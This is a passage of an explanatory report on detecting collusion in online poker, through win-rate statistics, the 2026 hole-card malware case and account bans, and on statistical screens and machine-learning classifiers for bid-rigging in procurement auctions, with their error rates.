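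After the case, PokerStars let only one player from each of several countries enter any one Double or Nothing tournament. This made it harder for colluders in the same country to play together, but it also separated honest players who had never met. Colluders in different countries could still play together.

PokerStars then replaced its double-or-nothing tournaments with a type called Fifty50, setting 15 February 2011 as the end date for the old format, according to GosuGamers' *Double or Nothing Sit & Go's Out, Fifty50's In*. Play still stopped when half the players were out, but the survivors split only half the prize money equally and the rest in proportion to their chips. In the ten-player example, each survivor would get $50 back plus a share of the remaining $250.

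Under the new format, a player who gave chips away also gave up prize money. Partners who shared their winnings could lose less, because the chips were still worth money to the other partner. But saving a partner from elimination now earned the pair only an extra $50, down from $100, so this kind of collusion paid less even when nobody detected it.

### Win rates that looked impossible

Customers also played a large part in exposing "superusers", accounts that could see opponents' hole cards, at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet. Sofen (2026) writes in *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?* that no superuser scandal of that size has come to light in online poker since the 2000s.

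In 2006, before the scandal broke, Absolute Poker assured customers that it shuffled the deck ten times for each game and that an outside testing company had certified its random number generator. Those checks could show that the deal was fair, but they couldn't protect players from someone who could see their cards.

Players can pool their hand histories and look for accounts that win more than skill and luck could plausibly explain. As an illustration, suppose an excellent honest player wins an average of 10 big blinds per 100 hands, and that luck makes the result of each 100 hands vary with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After 10,000 hands, the standard error of the average is

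100 ÷ √(10,000 ÷ 100) = 10 big blinds per 100 hands

An account that wins 60 per 100 hands over this period is therefore five standard errors above the excellent player's average. If results follow a normal distribution, an equally good honest player would do at least this well by luck only about once in 3.5 million attempts. A result three standard errors above average would be much less convincing, because about 135 of 100,000 such players would do at least that well by chance.

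This calculation requires no hole cards or theory of how the account is cheating. But an analyst can't tell from a high win rate alone whether the account belongs to someone who sees opponents' cards, someone whose partners are helping, or a bot that plays very well. An analyst who also has the hole cards shown at the end of hands can check whether the account's unusual decisions fit the cards its opponents held.

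PartyPoker has since made this sort of analysis harder for customers, who can now download only their own hands, a day later, with opponents' names removed. Pasanen said the site made the change because players were using databases to build detailed profiles of opponents, including some they had never played, and exploiting them. Similar tracking existed by 2005, when Sports Illustrated described a service that tracked more than 600,000 players and coloured their names to show who was a "fish" and who was a "shark".

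Pasanen's team is confident it can find cheats by other means. But customers who can't follow an opponent from one session to the next are much less likely to find the cheats the site has missed.

### Malware and the two-million-hand review

In September 2026, an anonymous security researcher said on X that someone had put remote-access software on the computers of about 30 high-stakes players. According to the posts, which Sofen reported, whoever ran the software could see a player's screen, including the hole cards, and take control of the mouse and keyboard. The activity dated back to 2024.

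Tupikova (2026) explains in *Malware in Jurojin and IntuitiveTables Updates Exposed High-Stakes Hole Cards* that the attacker got the cards from players' own computers, without breaking into a poker site, through two programs that help people play at several tables at once. The makers of Jurojin, one of the programs, said a known cheater was trying to see the cards of particular opponents.

*Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) summarises a later investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, which reported that the compromised programs may have reached more than 1,000 users, but that the attacker activated the spying functions only against selected high-stakes players. One professional discovered the remote-access program after an AI assistant flagged it, then found signs that someone had monitored their screen 11 times.

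This was card viewing, not collusion, because the victims were not helping the person who watched their screens. But a site could look for it much as it would look for partners who share hole cards.

At least one site seems to have recognised the cheating from play alone. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the site banned an account allegedly used in the attack and confiscated $100,000. Patrick Leonard, a professional player who promotes the site, said the account had played there for less than a week. He said the security team did not know exactly how the user was cheating, but "it was obvious he had more information than other players".

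It is less clear what first drew the site's attention to the account. Mario Mosböck, another player who promotes the site, credited its security team, while the poker news outlet *Poker Red* reported that someone had warned the site. Richards says the discovery came more than two years before the scandal broke, and Leonard says about one year. Both players also have an interest in making the site look good. Even so, the site banned the account before anyone had publicly identified the malware, which is evidence that investigators can recognise the use of hidden information without knowing where it came from.

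Leonard also said that around 100 players had reported the account to other sites years earlier, citing win rates that were probably impossible and hands that made no sense. According to Leonard, the account kept playing and withdrawing money on those sites. In September 2026, the poker coach Patrick Howard sent GGPoker a report that asked for further investigation without directly accusing the account of cheating. GGPoker later contacted Howard about the investigation.

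Conneller reports that another site, Americas Cardroom, reviewed two million hands from its own games, found no evidence of cheating and refused refunds, though some players question its conclusions. The two sites' findings could both be correct, because a cheater may have used stolen cards on one site and not on the other.

The strength of the review depends on how many of the two million hands could have contained the cheating. Suppose an attacker could see an opponent's cards in 2,000 of them, or 0.1%. Even very suspicious play in those hands would barely change an average over all two million. A review of only those 2,000 hands would have a much better chance of finding the cheating.

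Evidence from the victims' computers could help a site choose which hands to analyze. If the site knew when spying software was showing a player's screen to someone else, it could compare how the suspect played against that player during those periods and at other times. An honest opponent should play much the same way in both, after allowing for the cards and bets. If the suspect was much better at folding to strong hands and calling bluffs while the software was active, that would be hard to explain innocently. The test would have little power if the software had been active for only a few dozen hands.

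Since the scandal, AceGuardian has released open-source code that players can use to check hands for signs of a superuser, according to PokerNews' *New Open-Source Superuser Detection Software Released to the Public* (2026). Because the code is public, cheats can study it, but outsiders can also examine its method and test it on honest players' hands, which they can't do with PartyPoker's in-house tool.

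### Wrongful bans and missing error rates

Operators have released figures on the cheats they say they caught, including PokerStars' 38 accounts, but none of these announcements gives an error rate. Payment Expert's *firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that a team trained by former professionals to spot suspicious play closed 277 bot accounts at partypoker. Poker King's *Online Poker Rooms* reports that 888poker refunded $362,893 in 2023 to players who had lost to bots or users of real-time assistance (software that advises a player during a hand). The partypoker and 888poker figures concern cheating other than collusion.

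Without one, nobody can tell what share of the closed accounts belonged to colluders, or what share of colluders the sites caught. Nobody can rank the sites' detection by how many accounts they close either, because a site that closes twice as many as its rival may have better detection, more cheating or more wrongful bans.

The former PokerStars employee told the BBC that 95% of complaints came from customers who were bitter about losing and had not encountered any collusion. This figure is an insider's recollection, and it presumably relied on the judgement of investigators who could miss collusion. It also doesn't measure how often the site's automatic alerts were wrong, or how often the site closed honest players' accounts.

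It is hard to judge from outside whether an individual account closure was fair. A player called "Jane0123", for example, wrote on the Two Plus Two forum that PokerStars had closed their account for allegedly colluding with the Chinese ring by "whipsawing", a tactic in which partners keep raising to trap an opponent between them. Marcus includes neither the player's hands nor PokerStars' evidence.

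Successful appeals would reveal some wrongful bans, but not the full error rate. Suppose a site closed 100 accounts, ten of the owners appealed and two won. If those two decisions were right, the site made at least two mistakes. The 90 who didn't appeal might all have been guilty, or some might have been innocent and seen no point in arguing with a site that wouldn't show them its evidence.

Pasanen said PartyPoker's team had asked players suspected of using real-time assistance to record themselves, stream their play live or come to the office. In the most extreme case, the team sent two employees to a player's house for a week so that one could be present whenever the player was online. It then compared the supervised hands with the player's earlier ones.

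Supervised play can help clear a player the site suspects of relying on software, because a skilled player can keep playing well while watched. It is less useful for collusion, because colluders can play honestly under supervision, just as innocent friends can. Comparing their supervised play with their earlier play would be informative mainly if they had regularly helped each other before and the pattern disappeared under supervision. Even then, they might say that being watched had made them nervous.

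Regulators could ask for better records. Both the Gambling Commission and the AGCO require operators to monitor how well their policies work, but their collusion rules neither limit the error rate nor require operators to publish it. Under the British guidance, sites should keep the evidence when an investigation ends in a closed account, along with the reason for the investigation and whether a customer prompted it. The guidance has no similar provision for investigations that clear the player. Records of those investigations would be needed to work out how many of a site's flags its own reviewers reject.

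Even complete records would not include colluders whom nobody suspected. A site could estimate how many it misses by running Yan's blind experiment on its own investigators, with hired colluders, and refunding the opponents afterwards. The estimate would be fair only for people who colluded in roughly the same way as the hired players, so the site would need to include cautious pairs as well as greedy ones.

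The base rate of collusion strongly affects what share of flags are correct, and it is also uncertain. Aaron Todd, an editor at the website Casino City Times, told the BBC that at least 95% of games were completely honest. The article gives no basis for this figure.

### How colluders avoid detection

The simplest way to avoid detection is to collude for only a short time. Goldman said in 2005 that "the real challenge is to collude for more than a few hands", because the site's records could expose a pattern after that. Partners can stop early or return under new accounts. Closing an account keeps a colluder out only if the site can recognise them when they come back.

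Cheaters who move to another site may not need to disguise themselves. The account in the 2026 case allegedly continued to play elsewhere after one site banned it. When sites don't share evidence, each has to collect its own, and the cheater can win money from its customers in the meantime.

Colluders can also rotate partners, which spreads the evidence in the hand histories across many pairs. Their forum posts can still expose them. The BBC found people on Russian poker forums openly discussing "team play", exchanging usernames and Skype addresses, and recruiting four or five players for a team.

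Restrained play is harder to counter because it can work even if a site knows every player's identity. In the earlier win-rate example, an account winning 60 big blinds per 100 hands stood five standard errors above an excellent honest player after 10,000 hands. If its owner cheated just enough to win 15 per 100, the site would need a million hands to reach the same level of evidence. The owner would earn much less per hand but could continue for far longer.

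A site can lower its threshold to catch cautious cheats sooner, but it will also flag more honest players who have been lucky or play unusually. If it ranks alerts by how suspicious they look, as PokerStars described, cautious colluders may stay near the bottom of the queue for as long as investigators have more obvious cases.

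## How do auction screens separate rigged bids from competitive ones?

A poker site can look up every player's hole cards, but a competition authority usually can't see what a job would cost each bidder. It has the bids, the bidders' names and perhaps the buyer's own estimate of a fair price. Economists have designed several tests that work with this limited data. They differ mainly in how they make up for the missing cost information.

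### Why cover bids leave traces

An honest contractor estimates the cost of labour, materials and transport, then adds a margin that depends on how strong the competition looks. A firm submitting a cover bid, which is meant to lose, can skip both steps. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2014) describes Japanese construction cartels in which usually only the chosen winner paid to estimate the project's cost. Any other member that won by accident would have had to carry out a job it had never priced.

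Huber and Imhof (2018), in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, describe how four Swiss road-building cartels worked. The members first chose a winner, considering each firm's location, spare capacity and specialism. They then set the winner's price and shared it so that the others could bid above it. These cover bids couldn't be much higher, because the buyer had some idea of what a realistic bid looked like. They also couldn't be too close to the winning bid, because Swiss buyers consider quality and references as well as price, and might have given the contract to a firm that was only slightly more expensive.

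The cover bids therefore tended to fall in a narrow band a little above the winning bid, and their order within it need not have been related to the firms' costs.

### Narrow spreads and wide gaps

Two simple measures pick up this pattern. The coefficient of variation measures how spread out the bids are compared with their average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids ÷ mean of all bids

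The relative difference compares the winner's lead with the spread of the losing bids:

relative difference = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

The table applies both to two made-up tenders for the same road, each with five bids.

| | Competitive tender | Rigged tender |
|---|---|---|
| Bids ($ thousand) | 1,000; 1,030; 1,090; 1,150; 1,230 | 1,200; 1,250; 1,260; 1,275; 1,290 |
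| Mean of all bids | 1,100 | 1,255 |
| Standard deviation of all bids | 92.7 | 34.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 30 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 85.4 | 17.5 |
| Relative difference | 0.35 | 2.86 |

Real tenders show similar differences. A cartel rigged road contracts in the canton of Ticino from 1999 to 2005. Huber and Imhof report that the coefficient of variation of bids averaged 3.4% during the cartel and 8.9% afterwards, while the average relative difference fell from 4.15 to 0.84.

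The gap between the two lowest bids doesn't reliably distinguish rigged tenders from competitive ones by itself. Across all four Swiss cartels, it averaged 4.0% of the lowest bid in rigged tenders and 4.9% in competitive ones. The competitive average was higher because honest bidders sometimes win by a very large margin. A gap is more suspicious when the losing bids are close together.

Even on the better measures, rigged and competitive tenders overlap a good deal. The coefficient of variation was as low as 1.5% in one competitive tender and as high as 13.7% in one rigged tender. An analyst can learn more by examining many tenders or by combining several measures, as Huber and Imhof do with machine learning.

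The Swiss data were also unusually clean because every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. A bid from even one outsider can hide the pattern. If an honest firm with high costs had bid $1.4 million in the rigged tender above, in place of the $1.29 million cover bid, the cartel would still have won at its chosen price, but the coefficient of variation would have risen to 5.8% and the relative difference would have dropped to 0.72.

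Shared costs can produce the same pattern without collusion. Suppose four of the five contractors buy asphalt from the same plant at the same price, and the fifth owns a plant near the road. The four would submit similar bids, and the fifth could bid well below them. The five bids might be exactly those in the rigged column. Contractors who rely on the same subcontractor for most of the work would also bid close together, although that alone would not explain one much lower bid.

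These measures are attractive mainly because they need only the list of bids, which a competition authority can often get from the buyer without alerting the bidders. But the authority also has to know what is normal for the market. Huber and Imhof could compare each cartel's bids with bids in the same market after the cartel ended, whereas an authority looking for an undiscovered cartel has no such period for comparison.

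### Losing bids in the wrong order

The order of the losing bids is useful if an analyst has some information about costs. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied auctions for state highway contracts on Long Island, New York, in the early 1980s. Several members of a cartel bid on most of the jobs. Porter and Zona explain that at meetings before each auction, the members apparently chose one serious bidder and its price, and the others then often submitted phony higher bids.

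A contractor with a lot of unfinished work has less spare capacity, so taking on another job costs it more. If everyone bids honestly, such cost differences should help predict the full ranking of the bids, from lowest to highest. Porter and Zona found that the bids and rankings of firms outside the cartel were related to measures of their costs, but the ranking of the cartel's higher bids was unrelated to similar measures.

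An analyst who looks only at winning bids could miss collusion. A cartel makes more money if it gives each job to the member that can do it most cheaply, so its winning bids may follow costs just as competitive bids do. The analyst therefore has to examine the cartel's bids other than its lowest.

Suppose that two suspected firms both lost in each of 60 auctions, and that one was always busier than the other. Judging from honest firms' records, the busier firm should submit the higher bid about three-quarters of the time, or in 45 auctions. If the suspects chose their cover bids without regard to costs, the number would be closer to 30. The difference is almost four standard errors, so 60 auctions would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

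Without the comparison with honest firms, a weak link between backlog and bids could mean only that backlog is a bad measure of cost in that industry. Porter and Zona say they could detect the collusion because only some of the firms took part. If every bidder had belonged to the cartel, they would have had no honest bids from the same auctions for comparison.

Subcontracting could produce the same pattern without collusion. Firms that plan to pass most of the job to a subcontractor have little reason to adjust their bids for their own backlog. If several of them have the same quote, small differences in their margins will decide the order of their bids. Joint ownership could also produce the pattern, because a parent company might price a job carefully for one subsidiary and submit a casual higher bid through another. A busy firm may also bid high just to stay on the buyer's list for future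 work. Any of these could explain the Long Island results only if it applied much more to the suspected firms than to their rivals.

### Residuals that move together

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) developed two tests that use the size of each bid as well as its rank. Their data came from the Midwestern road-repair contracts in Harrington's subcontractor example, which were for seal coating in the 1990s. The average bid was about $175,000, and three of the firms had been convicted of collusion in the previous decade. Bajari and Abrantes-Metz later described the work.

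The tests begin with a regression, a formula fitted to past bids. In simplified form it is:

bid ÷ official cost estimate = constant + a × distance to the job + b × backlog + c × distance of the nearest rival + residual

The residual is the firm's actual bid minus the bid the formula predicts. If the formula predicts a bid of 99% of the official estimate and the firm bids 104%, the residual is +5 percentage points.

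One test checks whether different firms' residuals are independent, as those of honest bidders should be. Suppose firm A's residuals on five jobs are +5, −3, +4, −6 and 0, and firm B's are +4, −2, +5, −5 and −2. Their correlation is 0.95. We would expect this sort of pattern if B knew A's price and added a little to it each time. Collusion can also produce a negative correlation if two partners take turns winning, because one tends to bid lower than its costs and rivals would predict when the other bids higher.

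Bajari and Ye's other test, exchangeability, assumes that honest bidders with equal costs should bid alike. If A and B are equally far from a job, equally busy and facing similar rivals, swapping their names should not change the bids. An analyst can fit the formula separately for each firm and check whether a, b and c are the same. Honest contractors should also lower their bids when a strong rival is nearby, whoever that rival is. A contractor that does this for every nearby rival except one may be colluding with that rival.

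Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report that when the comparison of regressions was applied to the eleven largest firms, it found evidence against honest bidding only for two firms that the authorities had recently punished for bid rigging. That is encouraging, but with so few known colluders, we can't tell how many others the tests would miss.

Screens can be tested against a known cartel of dairies that sold milk to Ohio schools in the 1980s. In a later study, Porter and Zona modelled whether each dairy would bid and how much, using factors such as its distance from the school and the location of its rivals. According to Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, the models fit the bids of honest dairies well. The accused dairies' bids were too closely correlated to be independent, and so were their decisions about whether to bid.

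Both of Bajari and Ye's tests depend on accurate measures of cost. If a job is harder than the official estimate suggests, every contractor that visits the site will bid more, and all the residuals will rise together. Subtracting the average residual for each job removes much of this effect, but it won't help if only A and B share a subcontractor, as in Harrington's example.

A firm can fail the exchangeability test for honest reasons. For example, newer machines may make it less sensitive to distance or backlog than its rivals, so its bids follow a different formula. Two firms with the same owner may fail both tests because they share costs and have no wish to compete with each other. Finding a common owner would explain the pattern and tell investigators that the two firms may really be one competitor. The pattern could still be harmful, since the OECD lists shared ownership among the links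 that make collusion easier.

### Bids that no competitive firm would make

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), Chassang, Kawai and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by looking for bids that would be a mistake for a competitive firm, almost regardless of its costs. They noticed that in Japanese public works auctions, the winning bid was rarely just below the next-lowest bid.

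For each bid, Chassang and colleagues calculate a margin of victory or defeat:

margin = (own bid − lowest bid by anyone else) ÷ reserve price

A bid's margin is the bid minus the lowest rival bid, as a percentage of the reserve price, which is the most the buyer will pay. The margin is negative if the firm won and positive if it lost. Across all bids in about 7,100 auctions held by 14 municipalities, and in 78,000 held by the national government, many margins were within a few percent of zero, but surprisingly few were almost exactly zero.

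Huber and Imhof found the same kind of gap in Switzerland but could only show that it was larger than usual. Chassang and colleagues calculated how large a gap competitive bidding could produce.

Suppose a firm bids b for a job that will cost it c, and it has a probability D of winning. Its expected profit is D × (b − c). If it raised its bid by a fraction ρ, its probability of winning would fall to D′. A competitive firm has already chosen its most profitable bid, so the higher one can't be better:

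D × (b − c) ≥ D′ × ((1 + ρ) × b − c)

Moving the costs to one side gives:

D × b − D′ × (1 + ρ) × b ≥ (D − D′) × c

Raising a bid never improves the chance of winning, and a construction job never costs less than nothing. The right-hand side is therefore zero or more, which means that:

D ≥ (1 + ρ) × D′

A firm should already have raised its bids by 1% unless it expected to lose at least about 1% of its wins by doing so. The test doesn't need the firm's true cost because it assumes a cost of zero, which is the assumption most favourable to the firm. At zero cost, losing a job means giving up its whole price, so the firm has the strongest reason not to risk a higher bid.

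Analysts cannot observe how likely a firm thought it was to win at a given bid. But if firms observe past auctions and have roughly correct expectations, the average of those expectations should be close to how often they would actually have won, which analysts can count from the auction record. Suppose a firm won 200 of 1,000 auctions. The analyst counts how many of those 200 it would still have won with a bid 1% higher. A competitive firm should expect to lose at least two of them.

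The analyst has to choose the auctions using only information the firm had when it bid. This rules out looking only at auctions the firm won, because in nearly all of those it could have charged a little more and still won, but it couldn't have known that beforehand.

The test also needs a lot of data, because a firm that expected to lose two of its 200 wins would lose none about one time in seven by luck. When Chassang and colleagues applied the test to all the municipal auctions together, and then to all the national ones, it ruled out competition for only a very small share of the bids. They suggest that honest auctions in the data diluted the evidence from rigged ones.

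The result was stronger in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion in auctions before October 2009. Firms there could have raised their bids by 0.08% with almost no effect on their chance of winning. Chassang and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that at most 87% of the bids were competitive.

### Why didn't they bid lower?

Firms won 22.6% of the time with the same Tsuchiura bids. A firm that bid 2% less would have won 66.2% of the time if its rivals had not changed their bids.

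Whether the cut would have been profitable depends on costs. A firm that bids $1 million for jobs that cost it $950,000 has an expected profit of 22.6% of $50,000, or $11,300. If it bid $980,000, it would make only $30,000 on each job but would win much more often, and its expected profit would rise to $19,860, so a competitive firm would make the cut. If the jobs cost $980,000, however, the same cut would leave it with no profit. With these probabilities, the cut raises expected profit whenever the firm's markup over cost is more than about 3.1%.

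The downward test needs an assumption about the smallest plausible markup. Chassang and colleagues cite earlier markup estimates of 0.1% to 24% for highway contracts in Michigan and 2.9% to 26.1% in California. They also note that preparing a bid can cost 2.2% to 3.9% of the job's estimated price, so a firm with a very thin markup would have little reason to enter.

The two tests are more powerful together than alone. High costs could explain why a firm didn't cut its bid, but they make it harder to explain why the firm didn't raise it. A firm whose margin is 3% of its bid earns about 3% more on each job it wins if it raises the bid by 0.1%. If markups in Tsuchiura were at least 2.5%, the combined tests imply that at most 40% of the bids there were competitive. That limit is much lower than the 87% from small increases alone, but it depends on the assumed markup.

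The tests can also pick out individual firms. Chassang and colleagues examined the 30 most active firms in each dataset, again assuming a minimum markup of 2.5%. They found some non-competitive bidding by 18 of the municipal bidders and 24 of the national ones. At most 71% of one national bidder's bids could have been competitive.

### Honest reasons for missing close bids

Chassang and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. If firms were rounding their bids, the second-lowest bid should also be separated by a gap from those above it, but when they removed the lowest bid from every auction and repeated the calculation, they found none. Renegotiation after the auction doesn't explain the pattern either, because payments for extra work rose in proportion to the original bid.

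Common costs and shared subcontractors are less of a problem for these tests than for Bajari and Ye's. The tests allow firms' costs to be related, to differ between firms and to change between auctions. Even if every bidder had the same quote for asphalt, each would still want to raise its bid when it could do so without losing work.

Subcontracts between bidders are harder to dismiss. The tests assume that a losing firm gets nothing, but some losers may expect the winner to hire them. Such a firm would have less reason to cut its bid, but it would also risk less by raising it, so an expected subcontract makes the missing close bids harder to explain. The OECD treats repeated subcontracting to losing bidders as a warning sign in itself.

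Joint ownership could produce both patterns, because an owner gains little by cutting one subsidiary's bid to take work from another. Firms may also misjudge their rivals, but Chassang and colleagues doubt that ordinary mistakes explain the patterns, since the firms bid often enough to learn and would have gained a lot by cutting their bids. Random errors would also tend to fill in the gap around zero.

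Another possibility is that winning one job changes the cost of the next, contrary to what the tests assume. If a firm is close to full capacity, winning effectively costs it more, which would make a higher bid more attractive and the missing close bids even odder. If a firm gains valuable experience from a job, winning effectively costs it less. In an extreme case, the experience could be worth more than the job costs, and the argument about raising bids would no longer hold. That seems unlikely to be common in routine public works.

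The best evidence that collusion causes the gap comes from the Japanese competition authority's investigations of four groups of firms in the national data. Close losing bids were missing in all four groups before the investigations. Afterwards the gap disappeared among the installers of electric traffic signs, the bridge builders and the floodgate builders. It remained among suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who initially denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

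Competitive firms can pass these tests whatever their costs and information, so the tests should also be safe to use in policy. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) show that tests which competitive firms always pass don't create new ways to sustain collusion. Economists had worried that a cartel could enforce its agreement by threatening to get a disloyal member flagged, but a member that leaves the cartel and bids competitively will pass.

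### Bidding again half an hour later

Japan's national auctions offer another way to control for costs. The reserve price was secret. If every bid was above it, the buyer announced the lowest bid and asked the same firms to bid again, usually about 30 minutes later. An auction could have up to three rounds.

Kawai and Nakabayashi found in their 2014 draft that, in 8,089 auctions that went to a second round with at least five bidders, the lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again 96.7% of the time. This could happen honestly if that firm had the lowest costs, so they looked at auctions where the two lowest first-round bids differed by less than 1% of the reserve price. Firms with such close bids should have similar costs on average, and which of them comes first should be largely a matter of luck.

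Under competition, the second-lowest bidder should therefore win the rematch about half the time. It should arguably win more often, because it knows from the announcement that it lost narrowly, while the lowest bidder doesn't know that anyone was close behind. But it matched or beat the first-round leader in only 56 of 2,160 auctions, or 2.6%. If each rematch were a fair coin toss, 56 would be about 44 standard errors below the expected number.

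The lowest first-round bidder was almost certain to stay lowest in rebidding. But when the second- and third-lowest first-round bids were less than 1% apart, the third-lowest bidder matched or beat the second-lowest in 2,555 of 5,218 rebids, or 49%. If hidden cost differences explained why the lowest bidder stayed lowest, similar differences should also have kept the second-lowest ahead of the third-lowest.

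| First-round bids less than 1% apart | Rematches | Lower-ranked firm matched or beat the other |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second-lowest bidders | 2,160 | 2.6% |
| Second- and third-lowest bidders | 5,218 | 49.0% |

In hundreds of auctions, the second-lowest bidder from the first round lost the second round by a tiny margin, but it almost never won by one. A firm that didn't know what its rival would bid could hardly lose narrowly so often without also winning narrowly. Kawai and Nakabayashi think tacit collusion is an unlikely explanation, because the projects varied so much that firms would have struggled to guess each other's prices. In court cases, the chosen winner had often told the others what it would bid in each of the three rounds. Few other screens produce evidence that points to communication.

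The second-lowest bidder might have had an honest reason not to bid lower if its profit margin was already very thin. Kawai and Nakabayashi checked this with auctions that went to a third round. The same firm bid substantially less in that round, so it clearly had room to go lower, but it had almost never underbid the leader in the second round.

A firm could also be reluctant to overtake the leader because the two share an owner or because it expects a subcontract. Either could explain the results only if nearly every close second-placed firm had such a tie to the leader, while close third-placed firms had no similar reason to stay behind the second. This seems unlikely, because each auction had about ten bidders and, for some contracts, the government chose them at random from a list of approved firms.

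The pattern appeared across regions, years and types of work, and among about 90 firms that the authority had prosecuted in four cases. The published study, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), identifies more than 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of those in the data. They may not have rigged every job they won, so the 37% is not an estimate of the share of rigged auctions, but the findings suggest that bid rigging reached far beyond the prosecuted firms.

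### Close winners and close losers

Few buyers hold a second round, but comparing firms that almost tied is also useful without one. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes how it can help with two traditional warning signs, firms taking turns to win and the same firm keeping a contract year after year. Both patterns can occur without collusion. A contractor that has just won a large job may be too busy to bid low for the next, and a dairy that already delivers to a school may be able to keep supplying it cheaply.

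These advantages should make little difference to who wins when two bids are almost equal. Lower costs will help an incumbent that bids honestly to win more often overall, but it should be about as likely to lose a near-tie as to win one. If a cartel always leaves the contract with the incumbent, the incumbent will win the near-ties too.

The Ohio milk auctions fit this prediction. Outside Cincinnati, incumbents (dairies that already held the contract) won more often than other dairies, but they were about equally common among narrow winners and narrow losers. Around Cincinnati, where the dairies colluded, incumbents made up roughly 80% of narrow winners and about 20% of narrow losers.

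Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can also show whether firms are taking turns. Honest firms with full order books should lose more often, but when bids are nearly tied, the winners and losers should be about equally busy. In Japanese public works auctions, narrow winners had won less work in the previous 90 days, relative to their usual level, than narrow losers had, which suggests that some firms were taking turns.

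This method needs enough near-ties to compare and reliable bidder identities, since the analyst has to know which firm won last time. It also assumes the buyer treats bidders equally. If a school district let its current supplier see the lowest rival offer and beat it by a fraction of a cent, that supplier would win nearly all the close contests even if the dairies weren't colluding.

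## How often do auction screens err, and how do cartels escape them?

Bid rigging can produce closely bunched bids and isolated winners, but these sometimes appear in honest tenders too. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, programs that combine several screens to estimate the probability that a cartel rigged a tender. Training requires tenders already known to be rigged or honest, and researchers can use some of them to count the classifier's mistakes. The public therefore knows much more about the error rates of auction screens than about those of poker sites, but nearly all the figures come from cartels that the authorities had already caught.

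### Training on confirmed cartels

Huber and Imhof used 584 tenders from the four Swiss road-building cartels. They labelled 299 tenders from the cartel periods as collusive and the other 285, which came after a cartel had collapsed or an investigation had begun, as competitive. For each tender they calculated ten measures, including the coefficient of variation, the number of bidders and the average bid.

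They fitted the classifier to a random three-quarters of the tenders and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits and averaged the results.

Huber and Imhof's simplest useful formula has only two inputs. One is the coefficient of variation in per cent, and the other is the normalized distance, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids:

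log-odds of collusion = 1.74 + 0.89 × normalized distance − 0.61 × coefficient of variation

probability of collusion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The rigged tender in the earlier example, with bids from $1.2 million to $1.29 million, has a normalized distance of 2.2 and a coefficient of variation of 2.7%. The formula gives it an 89% probability of collusion. The competitive tender, with bids from $1 million to $1.23 million, gets 5%.

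The two main classifiers, a lasso and an ensemble, used more of the measures. The lasso is a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero, and the ensemble is a weighted average of several machine-learning methods. Both classified 84% of the test tenders correctly. The lasso missed 14% of the collusive tenders and wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive ones, while the ensemble missed 17% and wrongly flagged 15%.

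These figures apply when a tender is classed as collusive at a probability of 50% or more. An authority can raise the threshold to reduce false positives, but it then misses many more collusive tenders. At 70%, both classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of competitive tenders and missed about 30% of collusive ones. At 80%, they missed 40–45% of collusive tenders.

About half of the Swiss sample was collusive. If cartels had rigged only 5% of tenders, raising the ensemble's threshold from 50% to 70% would increase the share of flags that were correct only from about 23% to 27%.

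Huber and Imhof suggest looking at the share of tenders flagged across a whole market. If it is above half, they would consider opening an investigation immediately, and if it is between 20% and 50%, they would analyse the market further. In a market with 100 tenders, the ensemble should flag about 15 if all are honest and about 83 if all are rigged, so chance alone would almost never make an honest market look rigged or a rigged one look honest.

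But a classifier's mistakes in one market may have a common cause, such as a shared asphalt supplier, and looking at more tenders won't correct them. When Huber and Imhof trained the ensemble on three cartels and tested it on the fourth, it recognised 97% of the collusive tenders but wrongly flagged 25% of the competitive ones. A market with no cartel could therefore fall in the range that calls for further analysis.

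### From Switzerland to Okinawa

A competition authority with few cases might want to use a classifier trained in another country. Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, tested this approach with the Swiss data and construction tenders from Okinawa, Japan. Japan's competition authority inspected the Okinawan firms in June 2005 and punished 152 of them in March 2006.

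An ensemble trained and tested within Okinawa classified 97% of tenders correctly when it used the number of bids and the contract value as well as the screens, and 89% with the screens alone. Part of the 97% accuracy may have had little to do with collusion. After the cartel ended, the prefecture began inviting more firms to each tender, and for the largest contracts the most common number invited rose from 14 to 21. The number of bids could therefore indicate which period a tender came from, and that alone could be enough to classify many tenders correctly. The same problem can arise whenever all the collusive tenders come from before a certain date and all the competitive ones from after it.

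Huber and colleagues then trained classifiers in one country and tested them in the other. They compared an ensemble with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also tried centring the screens by subtracting each country's average from its values.

| Classifier | Trained in | Tested in | Missed / wrongly flagged, original screens | Missed / wrongly flagged, centred screens |
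|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Switzerland | Okinawa | 7% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
| Ensemble | Okinawa | Switzerland | 16% / 13% | 15% / 14% |
| Random forest | Switzerland | Okinawa | 53% / 26% | 59% / 8% |
| Random forest | Okinawa | Switzerland | 58% / 24% | 26% / 14% |

With the original screens, the random forest worked well within Okinawa but missed more than half of the collusive tenders when it was trained on Swiss tenders and tested on Okinawa's, and also when the two were swapped. The ensemble did much better, but the Swiss-trained version wrongly flagged a fifth of Okinawa's competitive tenders.

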